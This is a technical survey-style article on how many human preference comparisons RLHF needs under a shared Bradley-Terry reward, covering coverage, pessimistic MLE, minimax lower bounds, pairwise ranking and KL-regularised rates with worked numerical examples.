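# How many preference comparisons are needed to learn a good policy when all annotators share one reward

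## Preference data, the shared-reward assumption and what is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or any other agent, on people's judgements of its outputs. A person marks the better of two outputs, and training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. The method suits tasks where people easily recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a score for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups who independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it beside instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers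 a program can check.

Each judgement takes somebody's time, so it matters how many a method needs before its output is close to the best possible. Most of the mathematical work on this question makes the simplifying assumption that every label is a noisy report of a single reward function shared by all annotators. This is plainly untrue for many topics, but it gives the question a definite answer, which is the baseline for harder settings in which people disagree.

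### From a comparison to a policy

A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|x) of each answer a to each prompt x, so a language model is a policy. The model before preference training is the *reference policy*, π0, and it often generates the answers that people compare.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The dataset stores the prompt, the two answers and one bit recording which answer the annotator preferred.

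*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual sequence, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example. Developers first train a language model on text, then collect human comparisons and fit a *reward model*, a function that gives a numerical score to any answer to any prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Most of the theory treats a whole answer as one action, taken once per prompt, a set-up called a contextual bandit.

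### One reward behind every label

The link between rewards and labels is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r*(x, a) is the true reward, then the probability that an annotator prefers a to b on prompt x is

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Reward is measured here in log-odds, so the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that the better answer wins a comparison. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. The better answer wins 73% of comparisons when the difference is 1, 88% when it is 2, and more than 99% when it is 5.

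Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of random utility. At each comparison, the annotator perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. The errors are specific to each comparison and carry no information about the annotator.

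That is the content of the shared-reward assumption. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, annotators become interchangeable and conflicting labels become noise around a common truth. It is easiest to see in the standard estimator. The *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) is the reward r under which the observed labels are most probable, that is, the r that maximises

Σ log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

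with one term for each label. No term depends on who gave the label. Ten thousand labels from one person and one label from each of ten thousand people enter the sum in the same way, so a developer may pool them freely.

Suppose that 55% of labels favour answer A and 45% favour answer B. Under the shared-reward assumption, everyone slightly prefers A, with a reward gap of 0.2, and the 45% are errors. But the split would be the same if 55% of people firmly preferred A and 45% firmly preferred B. One label per person cannot distinguish these cases, but asking the same people twice could. If the noise in each label is independent, a person agrees with their own earlier label only about 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), whereas people with firm preferences always do. Preference datasets with one label per comparison cannot be checked this way, and if people do hold firm opposing preferences,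 a fitted gap of 0.2 does not describe either group.

The assumption also covers the amount of noise in annotators' choices. Liu and colleagues discuss models in which annotator j prefers a to b with probability σ(β_j(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b))), where β_j is large for a careful annotator and near zero for a careless one. These annotators agree about which answer is better but differ in how reliably they report it. The plain Bradley-Terry model sets every β_j to 1.

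### Only differences within a prompt can be learned

Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged. The label probabilities therefore stay the same, and no number of comparisons can detect the change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this holds for any shift f(x) that depends only on the prompt, because the factor e^(f(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the Bradley-Terry probability and cancels.

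Comparisons therefore cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. This does not prevent learning a good policy, because a policy only chooses among answers to a given prompt. Adding f(x) to the rewards for each prompt x changes the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of f(x), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Proofs still have to deal with the ambiguity, because a bound on the error of the reward itself is meaningless without a convention that fixes the shift. Zhu and colleagues fix it by requiring the coefficients of the reward to sum to zero. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, a 2025 paper, does not fix the shift and instead bounds the error in reward differences, since two rewards that differ by any function b(x) lead to the same policy.

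Multiplying all rewards by 2 does change the label probabilities, because the model fixes the size of the noise. The data therefore determine the scale of the rewards.

### Two objectives

"Close to the best policy" can mean two things, and the answer to the main question depends on which.

Under the *plain reward* objective, the value of a policy is its average reward,

J(π) = E[r*(x, a)],

where the prompt comes from a fixed distribution and the answer from π. The best policy simply gives the highest-reward answer to each prompt, every time. Zhu and colleagues use this objective.

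Developers of language models usually optimise something else. A learned reward is least reliable on answers unlike those that people compared, and a policy that chases it without restraint can drift towards exactly those answers. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

J_η(π) = E[r*(x, a)] − (1/η) E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x))].

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The penalty has weight 1/η, so a small η makes it strong. Rafailov and colleagues write β for 1/η, while Halpern and colleagues write β for η.

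The penalised objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in full. Take one prompt x and define

Z(x) = Σ_a π0(a|x) exp(η r*(x, a)) and π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) exp(η r*(x, a)) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, so π* is a proper policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r*(x, a) = (1/η) log(π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + (1/η) log Z(x).

Now put this expression for the reward into the objective. The two terms in log π0 cancel, and for each prompt what remains is

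(1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π* ∝ π0 exp(η r*), which is the reference probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

Any policy falls short of the penalised optimum by (1/η) times its average KL divergence from π*. Because log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels from reward differences, so the Bradley-Terry formula can be written using only π* and π0. Rafailov and colleagues use this cancellation in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

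A policy can be poor under one objective and nearly optimal under another. Suppose a prompt has two answers with rewards 0.2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Under plain reward, the best policy always gives the first answer. With a penalty at η = 1, the best policy gives it only 55% of the time, and at η = 10 it does so 88% of the time. A method that learns nothing and returns the reference policy falls 0.1 short of the best value on plain reward, but only about 0.005 short on the penalised objective with η = 1. A comparison of label counts across papers therefore has to start with the objective each paper uses.

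### Suboptimality, sample complexity and the hardest case

*Suboptimality* is the shortfall just computed, the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one under a stated objective. The largest suboptimality a developer will tolerate is usually written ε. *Sample complexity* is the number n of labelled comparisons that guarantees suboptimality of at most ε with high probability, usually written 1 − δ. The definition needs both the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ because the labels are random and an unlucky batch can mislead any method.

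The *minimax rate* is the best guarantee any algorithm can give on the hardest problem in a stated class, so it shows whether an algorithm's guarantee can be improved. Researchers establish it by finding an algorithm that achieves some rate and proving that no algorithm can beat it. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove a typical lower bound, which states that for any algorithm there is some problem in the class on which it needs at least a certain number of rounds. The hard problem may differ from one algorithm to the next. Because the minimax rate describes the worst case, a particular dataset can be much easier to learn from. The rate also depends on what the class allows, including the *reward range* B, a bound on the size of rewards. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contribute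 little information, and a wide range permits many of them.

### Coverage

Labels help only if they concern relevant answers. *Coverage* measures how well the data represent the answers that a target policy would give. When the data come from π0, a common measure for a policy π is the largest value of π(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all prompts and answers. If the best policy always gives an answer that π0 produces once in a thousand tries, the ratio for that answer is 1,000, and a developer sampling from π0 needs about 1,000 samples to see it once.

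*Single-policy coverage* applies the measure to the best policy alone. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses this form, with the penalised optimum π* as the target. If rewards lie between 0 and B, then Z(x) is at least 1, so the ratio π*/π0 is at most e^(ηB). This bound is about 150 when ηB = 5 and about 22,000 when ηB = 10.

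*All-policy coverage* is far more demanding, because it requires the same bound on the ratio to hold for every policy under consideration. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so π0 must give at least one of them a probability of about 10^(−470) or less. A policy that always produces that answer pushes the ratio to about 10^470 or more. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies this condition under the name global coverage, along with a local version that covers only policies within a given KL divergence of π0.

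Zhao and colleagues use a measure that, unlike ratios of probabilities, accounts for similarity between answers. For any two candidate reward functions, they divide the squared difference on a single answer by the average squared difference on answers from π0. If the largest such ratio is small, two reward functions that nearly agree on the data must nearly agree on every answer. When the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, a well-chosen π0 reduces the largest ratio to the order of d, regardless of the number of answers.

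### Human labels and generated answers

Sample complexity counts human labels. Training also uses answers that the model generates and no person sees, and there can be far more of these than labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people gave feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions with Atari games and simulated robots. About an hour of human time was enough to train some new behaviours. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that, in this method, labelled episodes train the reward model and the agent then uses unlabelled ones to refine its behaviour.

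Foster and colleagues write T_data for the number of queries to the source of feedback and T_comp for the number of samples drawn from the model. Their feedback is a numerical reward for each answer, though they note that their main algorithms extend to comparisons. They show theoretically that a reference policy that seldom gives good answers need not raise the number of feedback queries if the algorithm explores deliberately, but it does impose a lower bound on the number of samples. A method that needs few labels may therefore need a great deal of computation. When labels come from people, they are usually scarcer than samples, so n refers to the number of labels.

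### Two answers and one prompt

The most common rate in the field already appears in the simplest possible problem, which has one prompt and two answers whose rewards differ by 0.2. The objective is plain reward, so the task is to identify the better answer. Annotators compare the pair n times, and the method picks the answer that wins more often.

The better answer wins each comparison with probability p = σ(0.2), which is about 0.55. The method errs only if its share of the n labels falls to one half or lower, about 0.05 below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent observations strays from its expectation, limits the probability of a drop of t or more to e^(−2nt²). Setting t = p − 1/2 and asking for at most a 5% chance of error gives

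n ≥ ln(20) / (2(p − 1/2)²),

or about 600 labels. Halve the gap to 0.1 and p falls to about 0.525. The margin t halves, its square shrinks by a factor of four, and the requirement becomes about 2,400.

| Reward gap | Better answer wins | Labels for 95% confidence (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 29 |
| 0.4 | 60% | about 150 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 600 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | about 9,600 |

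For small gaps Δ, the margin p − 1/2 is close to Δ/4, so roughly 8 ln(1/δ)/Δ² labels are needed. If the gap is smaller than ε, picking the wrong answer loses less than ε in reward, so no labels are needed. Gaps much larger than ε need fewer labels than gaps near ε. The hardest problem therefore has a gap of about ε, which gives a sample complexity proportional to 1/ε².

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of labels needed. By a normal approximation, majority vote needs about 270 labels for a gap of 0.2 and 1,080 for a gap of 0.1. Halving the gap still quadruples the number of labels, and no other rule would avoid this, because majority vote is the best rule when nothing favours either answer in advance. The number grows as 1/Δ² because, after n labels, the observed share typically differs from its expected value by about 1/(2√n), and this difference must be smaller than Δ/4 for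 the preference to show.

This calculation treats each prompt separately. A thousand unrelated prompts with gaps of 0.2 would need about 600,000 labels, and users of a language model rarely type the same prompt twice. A useful guarantee therefore needs some structure that makes labels on one prompt informative about others. The simplest is a reward that is linear in d known features. Zhu and colleagues show that, with suitable coverage, about d/ε² labels are then enough, regardless of the number of prompts.

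## A fixed set of comparisons and a linear reward

The figure of d/ε² labels comes from an *offline* problem, in which a method must choose a policy using n labelled comparisons that have already been collected, without requesting more. Zhu and colleagues solved this problem for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and later authors often use their rate as a baseline. They found that the usual estimate of the reward improves with n about as fast as any estimate can. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward can still be poor, so they proposed a more cautious policy with a better guarantee.

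### A reward with d unknown weights

The true reward has the form

r*(x, a) = θ*ᵀφ(x, a).

Here φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe answer a to prompt x, and θ* is an unknown list of d weights. The product θᵀφ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. In a language model, the features are usually the numbers that the network produces just before its final layer. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) uses Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, where d is 2,048. Because the features are known, the learner only has to estimate the d weights from the labels.

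Zhu and colleagues assume that every feature vector has length at most L and that θ* has length at most B. Rewards then lie between −LB and LB, so the reward range here is LB, not B alone.

For comparison i, let u_i be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let y_i be 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, y_i = 1 with probability σ(θ*ᵀu_i). Finding the MLE θ̂ among weights of the allowed length is therefore logistic regression with inputs u_i and labels y_i.

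Some weights will be more accurate than others, depending on which features varied in the data. The covariance matrix of the feature differences records this:

M = (1/n) Σ u_i u_iᵀ.

Let e = θ̂ − θ* be the error in the weights. Its M-norm is ‖e‖_M = √(eᵀMe). The square of this norm is the average of (eᵀu_i)², the mean squared error in the estimated reward difference over the pairs that annotators compared. Suppose 90% of comparisons are between answers that differ only by one unit of accuracy, and the other 10% are between answers that differ only by one unit of politeness. Then ‖e‖_M² = 0.9e₁² + 0.1e₂². If ‖e‖_M is 0.1, the weight on accuracy is off by at most 0.11, but the weight on politeness may be off by as much as 0.32.

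The main estimate is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_M ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a fixed constant and γ measures how informative the least informative label can be.

### Why the error shrinks like √(d/n)

The MLE minimises the loss ℓ(θ), which is the negative average log-likelihood per label. The proof shows that this loss rises steeply enough away from θ*, and that randomness in the labels can shift its minimum only a little.

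The steepness comes from the curvature of the logistic function. The second derivative of −log σ(z) is

σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

This is 1/4 at z = 0 and only 0.007 at z = 5, where the label is nearly certain. Since every reward difference lies between −2LB and 2LB, the curvature never falls below γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). Moving from θ* to θ* + e therefore changes the loss by at least

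gᵀe + (γ/2)‖e‖_M²,

where g is the gradient of the loss at θ*.

If the labels matched their probabilities exactly, g would be zero. In fact,

g = −(1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i) u_i, with p_i = σ(θ*ᵀu_i),

so g is an average of independent errors, each with mean zero. Its natural size is gᵀM⁻¹g. Each label has variance of at most 1/4, and the sum of u_iᵀM⁻¹u_i over all n comparisons is exactly nd, so the expected value of gᵀM⁻¹g is at most d/(4n). This is where the dimension enters. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms then shows that, with probability 1 − δ, gᵀM⁻¹g is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

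Because θ̂ minimises the loss, its loss is no greater than that of θ*. The two facts above then give

(γ/2)‖e‖_M² ≤ −gᵀe ≤ √(gᵀM⁻¹g) · ‖e‖_M,

and dividing by ‖e‖_M gives the bound. If some direction never appears in the data, M has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues then add a small number λ to its diagonal, which adds λB² under the square root.

Let f be the right-hand side of the bound. The weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ f form a *confidence set*, which contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in the directions the data cover well and long in the others.

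### An accurate fit with a bad policy

The *greedy* policy, which gives the answer with the highest reward estimated from θ̂, can fail. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example that has one prompt, four answers and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare a1 with a2 n − 1 times and a2 with a3 once. They never compare the best answer, a4, with anything, but its reward equals the second weight, which the comparisons of a1 with a2 measure.

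The first weight is the problem, because the only evidence about it is the single comparison of a2 with a3. The true reward of a3 is 1 higher than that of a2, so a2 wins with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If a2 wins, the MLE of the first weight is positive. Then a1 seems better than a4 and a2 seems better than a3, so the greedy policy chooses a1 or a2 and loses at least 1 in reward.

Zhu and colleagues state that the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n > 1. Their proof multiplies 0.26 by 0.5, a lower bound on the chance that the second weight is also reasonably accurate. This step assumes n > 500, but it is unnecessary because a positive first weight puts a1 above a4 and a2 above a3 whatever the second weight is. Without this step, the expected loss is at least 0.26 for every n > 1. This figure allows for the chance, about 2% at most, of a small sample in which a1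 beats a2 almost every time and the limit on the length of θ forces the first weight below zero.

Meanwhile, the error in the norm of M goes to zero. The first weight affects only one of the n comparisons, so an error of 2 in that weight adds just 4/n to the squared error. The estimate is very accurate on the pairs in the data, but the greedy policy also chooses actions outside those pairs if their estimated rewards are high.

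In this example, comparisons of a2 with a3 make up a share 1/n of the data, so the sampling distribution changes as the dataset grows. If the share stayed at 1%, 2,900 comparisons would include about 29 of this pair, enough to rank two answers with a reward gap of 1 correctly with 95% confidence. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) distinguish these two cases in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. If the probability of drawing each pair is fixed, the MLE for a finite set of answers converges to the true reward, and the loss of the greedy policy goes to zero. Their example of failure has three answers and one pair drawn with probability 1/n.

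The four-answer example shows that for any n, there is a dataset of n comparisons that covers the best answer well and still misleads the greedy policy with substantial probability. Good coverage of the best answer therefore cannot guarantee a good greedy policy, however large n is. This does not mean that greedy training stays bad as labels accumulate. Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the example resembles problems in which d is comparable to n and coverage is uneven. Language model datasets may well be like this, because many features may vary in only a handful of comparisons.

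### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

*Pessimistic MLE* uses the same estimate but values each policy by the worst reward that the confidence set allows. It has four steps.

1. Fit θ̂ and compute M from the comparisons.
2. Build the confidence set of radius f around θ̂.
3. For each policy π, compute its average features m_π = E[φ(x, π(x))] and find the lowest value of θᵀ(m_π − v) over the confidence set, where v is a fixed reference vector.
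4. Return the policy for which this lowest value is greatest.

The minimum over the ellipsoid has an exact formula,

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(m_π − v) − f √((m_π − v)ᵀM⁻¹(m_π − v)).

The first term is the estimated value, and the second is a penalty that grows when the policy relies on features that rarely varied in the data.

In the four-answer example, suppose that v = 0 and the confidence set contains θ*. Pessimistic values then never exceed true ones, so a1 and a2 score at most −0.9 and −1. Answer a3 has no features, so it scores exactly 0. The method therefore starts by giving a3, which is only 0.1 worse than the best answer, and switches to a4 once f falls below the estimated second weight.

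The general guarantee follows from the same reasoning. Pessimistic MLE can prefer a worse policy to the best one, π*, only because the penalty has lowered the value of π*. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which Ĵ undervalues π*. Both θ* and the worst-case weights lie within f of θ̂, which gives

suboptimality ≤ 2fΛ, where Λ = √((m_π* − v)ᵀM⁻¹(m_π* − v)).

With γ fixed, this is of order Λ√(d/n). Λ is a form of single-policy coverage, since it involves only the features of the best policy. In the earlier example with accuracy and politeness, if the best policy differs from v by one unit of accuracy, Λ² is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If it differs by one unit of politeness instead, Λ² is 10, and the same guarantee needs nine times as many labels. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover the best policy badly but a decent one well, pessimistic MLE is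 still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the decent one.

Zhu and colleagues tested the greedy and pessimistic policies on the four-answer example, with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. As n grew, the MLE's error in the norm of M fell and the pessimistic policy's loss approached zero, but the greedy policy did not improve. These results agree with the theory, but they are not evidence about ordinary datasets, because Zhu and colleagues built the example to make the greedy policy fail.

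### The reference vector

The choice of the vector v can determine whether the bound is informative, even though subtracting the same vector from the features of every answer leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two answers, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1) or its negative, so M has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. The first weight can't be learned from these comparisons, but it isn't needed to choose between the answers because both have the same first feature.

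If the first answer is the best one and v = 0, the method must bound the reward of (1, 1), which includes the unknown first weight. With λ added to the diagonal, Λ² = 1/λ + 1/(1 + λ), which is large when λ is small. A larger λ does not help, because it adds λB² to f², so the product fΛ stays at least of order B for every λ and every number of labels. If v is instead the features of the second answer, the difference from v is (0, 1), Λ is at most 1, and the bound shrinks like 1/√n.

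Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so a sensible confidence bound must also be on a difference. A suggested rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data.

### No method can do much better

Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that Λ√(d/n) is the right rate for the class of problems with v = 0 and a coverage number of at most Λ. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem in the class.

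The hard problems consist of d/3 unrelated prompts with three answers each. On every prompt, a3 has reward 0 and a2 has reward 1/d + Δ. The reward of a1 is either 1/d or 1/d + 2Δ, independently for each prompt, so a1 is either worse or better than a2 by Δ. A fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons are between a1 and a3, and the rest are between a2 and a3.

Each prompt has 3n/d comparisons, of which 6n/(dΛ²) involve a1. As with the two answers in the previous section, detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² labels. If Δ is of order Λ√(d/n), there are too few labels to tell reliably which answer is better, so any method chooses wrongly on a constant fraction of prompts and its average loss is of order Δ. The number of comparisons needed has a factor of d because the method has to solve d/3 separate problems, and a factor of Λ² because only a small share of the labels involve a1.

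The argument applies to every method that works from the given comparisons, including those that never fit a reward. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) contains another lower bound for purely offline methods, which also depends on coverage and dimension. Zhu and colleagues extend their upper bounds to rankings of several answers and to comparisons of whole trajectories.

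### From the rate to a number of labels

Setting Λ√(d/n) equal to the tolerated loss ε and solving for n gives

n ≈ dΛ²/ε².

With d = 100, Λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 40,000 labels. Halving ε raises it to 160,000. With the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B and ε = 0.1, it is about 820,000.

These figures leave out constant factors. The number of labels contains 1/γ² because f contains 1/γ, and this factor can be very large. Zhu and colleagues state their bound with γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), but their proof has 2LB in the exponents. The proof is consistent with their assumptions, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. The stated version would be correct if L bounded the length of feature differences instead of features. The table shows how each version changes the figure of 40,000 labels above.

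| Reward range LB | 1/γ² as stated | Labels | 1/γ² from the proof | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1.0 million | 91 | 3.6 million |
| 2 | 91 | 3.6 million | 3,200 | 130 million |
| 5 | 22,600 | 900 million | 490 million | 19 trillion |

A range of 5 is realistic because it allows one answer to beat another 99% of the time, which is common when one of them is nonsense. The last row is a worst case rather than a forecast, since the proof assigns every comparison the curvature of the most lopsided pair allowed, although many real comparisons are between answers of similar quality. If all compared answers had nearly equal rewards, 1/γ² would be close to 16 whatever LB was.

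The lower bound does not show that the large factors are necessary either. The hard problems used to prove it have L = B = 1, so it shows that pessimistic MLE is optimal in d, n and Λ for a fixed reward range, but not how the number of labels must grow with that range. Later work removes the exponential factor in some settings.

### Ranking the answers to one prompt

Statisticians had already studied the single-prompt case as a ranking problem. If each of d answers has its own weight, so that φ(x, a) has a 1 in the position for a and zeros elsewhere, then the weights are the rewards. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) analysed this problem in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for items of any kind, such as chess players or search results. The error bound of Zhu and colleagues generalises theirs.

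Shah and colleagues describe the data by a *comparison graph*, which has a point for each item and an edge for each pair that somebody compares, weighted by that pair's share of the comparisons. The matrix M is then the graph's Laplacian. The graph must be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two items. If it had two separate parts, adding 10 to every score in one part would leave all the label probabilities unchanged.

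In the norm of M, the smallest possible squared error is of order d/n for every connected graph, and the MLE attains it. The ordinary squared error, summed over the d scores, depends on the graph and is at best of order d²/n, or d/n per score. Comparing every pair equally often achieves this, and so does comparing every item with one common item (a star). A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, has an error of at least order d³/n. With 100 items, a chain needs at least on the order of 100 times as many comparisons as a star, because the scores at its two ends are linked only through 99 separate differences, whose errors accumulate.

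The star's good performance depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats C 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the model gives reward gaps of 1 and 2, so B should beat A 73% of the time even though nobody has compared them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) examines weaker models, which assume that the items have an order but not that win rates can be calculated from reward gaps. Under these models, a connected graph is not enough for consistent estimation. It is impossible if the graph contains a large group of items that are never compared with each other, such as all the items in a star except the center.

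Shah and colleagues also asked whether annotators should give numerical scores instead of comparisons. In their models, the error depends on d and n in the same way for both, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is. They found that the worst-case error grows without limit if the range of scores is unlimited, so estimating the scores themselves requires some assumption like LB.

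The single-prompt case also shows where the bound for pessimistic MLE is loose. In a star, with v set to the features of the central answer, each of the other answers appears in a share 1/(d − 1) of the comparisons, so Λ² = d − 1 and the bound gives about d²/ε² labels. But estimating d − 1 separate reward gaps to within ε takes only about (d log d)/ε² labels for a fixed reward range. The general bound is larger because it covers errors in all d weights at once, which is necessary when many prompts depend on different weights, as in the lower bound, but not when there is only one prompt.

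*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a measure of *connectivity* that covers both settings. It is the smallest ratio, over any two candidate rewards, of how much they disagree on the pairs in the data to how much they disagree on the answers that matter at test time. For a single prompt, this is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, on which the bound of Shah and colleagues also depends. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

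They computed this for four public preference datasets, fitting a linear reward to fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 comparisons from each. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, one of the four. A reward trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test pairs, predicted 78.4% of test preferences correctly. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had much lower connectivity and reached 74.0% and 74.8%. UltraFeedback did best, at 82.2%, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger differences between the learned rewards. The same number of labels can therefore produce a more or less accurate reward depending on which pairs annotators compared, though four datasets are too few to establish a relationship between connectivity and accuracy.

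### When few features matter, or the features change

With a dimension of 2,048, the bound requires many comparisons, but people's choices may depend on far fewer features. Yao and colleagues assume that only k of the d weights are nonzero, without assuming which ones. The best squared error, in the norm of M, then falls from order d/n to order (k/n) log(d/k). With d = 2,048 and k = 100, the error falls about sevenfold, ignoring constants.

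Reaching this rate exactly requires searching all sets of k features, which is impractical. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights is easy to compute and nearly as good, provided that the features are not too strongly correlated. On fixed features from Llama-3.2-1B, the penalty raised the accuracy of predicted preferences by at least 3% and kept roughly 4% to 8% of the weights. The theory concerns errors in the reward, and its consequences for policies are left to future work.

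Assuming fixed features is a simplification, because developers usually train the whole network when they fit a reward model. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the new bound contains a term that does not vanish as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

Pessimistic MLE is also hard to apply to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the confidence bound then takes a lot of computation to estimate, and that the guarantee needs bounded rewards. In their simulation, which had unbounded rewards, 60 comparisons, 10 or 20 answers and only one random seed, pessimistic MLE was no better than ordinary MLE at avoiding bad policies. A single surprising label can push an unbounded estimate so high that no reasonable penalty corrects it.

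The paper's alternative, *iterative data smoothing*, moves every label a little from 0 or 1 towards the reward model's predicted probability after each pass through the data. If annotators compared a pair many times, the model learns the preference before the labels have moved far. If they compared it once, the label drifts to about one half before the model has learned much, and the two answers keep nearly equal rewards. The timing matters because, in the paper's equations, every learned preference disappears if the process runs for ever.

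The method was tested on a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, labeled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for the true reward. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while the smoothed ones continued to improve. Policies trained on the ordinary models started to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed models kept gaining.

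InstructGPT's developers relied on a simpler safeguard, the KL penalty, and Zhu and colleagues see their theory as a rationale for it.

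## Learning with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

The KL penalty can also reduce the number of labels needed. Earlier analyses of the penalised objective gave a bound of about 1/ε² labels, the same as without the penalty. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved that about η/ε labels are enough when ε is small, where 1/η is the weight of the penalty. For ε = 0.01 and η = 1, that is 100 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and the complexity of the reward.

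The faster rate applies to the gap between the learned policy and the best penalised policy, which may earn much less reward than the best policy overall. Several of the theorems below also assume *observed rewards*, meaning that the learner sees a noisy numerical rating of each answer instead of a comparison between two answers.

### A small reward error costs very little

When a policy maximises reward alone, a tiny error in the estimated rewards can switch it from one answer to another if the two estimates are nearly equal. A penalised policy changes gradually, so an error of 0.1 in the reward gap between two answers changes their log-odds by 0.1η. The penalised objective is also flat at its maximum, so a small move away from the best policy lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the move.

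To see this exactly, take one prompt. Let r̂ be the estimated reward, Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r*(a) its error, and π̂ ∝ π0 exp(η r̂) the policy that the learner returns. Its penalised loss is (1/η) KL(π̂ ‖ π*). Now consider the policies that lie between π* and π̂,

π_t ∝ π0 exp(η(r* + tΔ)), for t from 0 to 1,

and let A(t) be the logarithm of the sum that normalises π_t. Differentiating gives

A′(t) = η E[Δ] and A″(t) = η² Var(Δ),

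with the mean and variance taken over answers from π_t. Since log(π̂/π*) = ηΔ − A(1) + A(0), the divergence KL(π̂ ‖ π*) equals A′(1) − A(1) + A(0). By Taylor's theorem this is A″(s)/2 for some s between 0 and 1, so

penalised loss = (η/2) Var(Δ) over answers from π_s.

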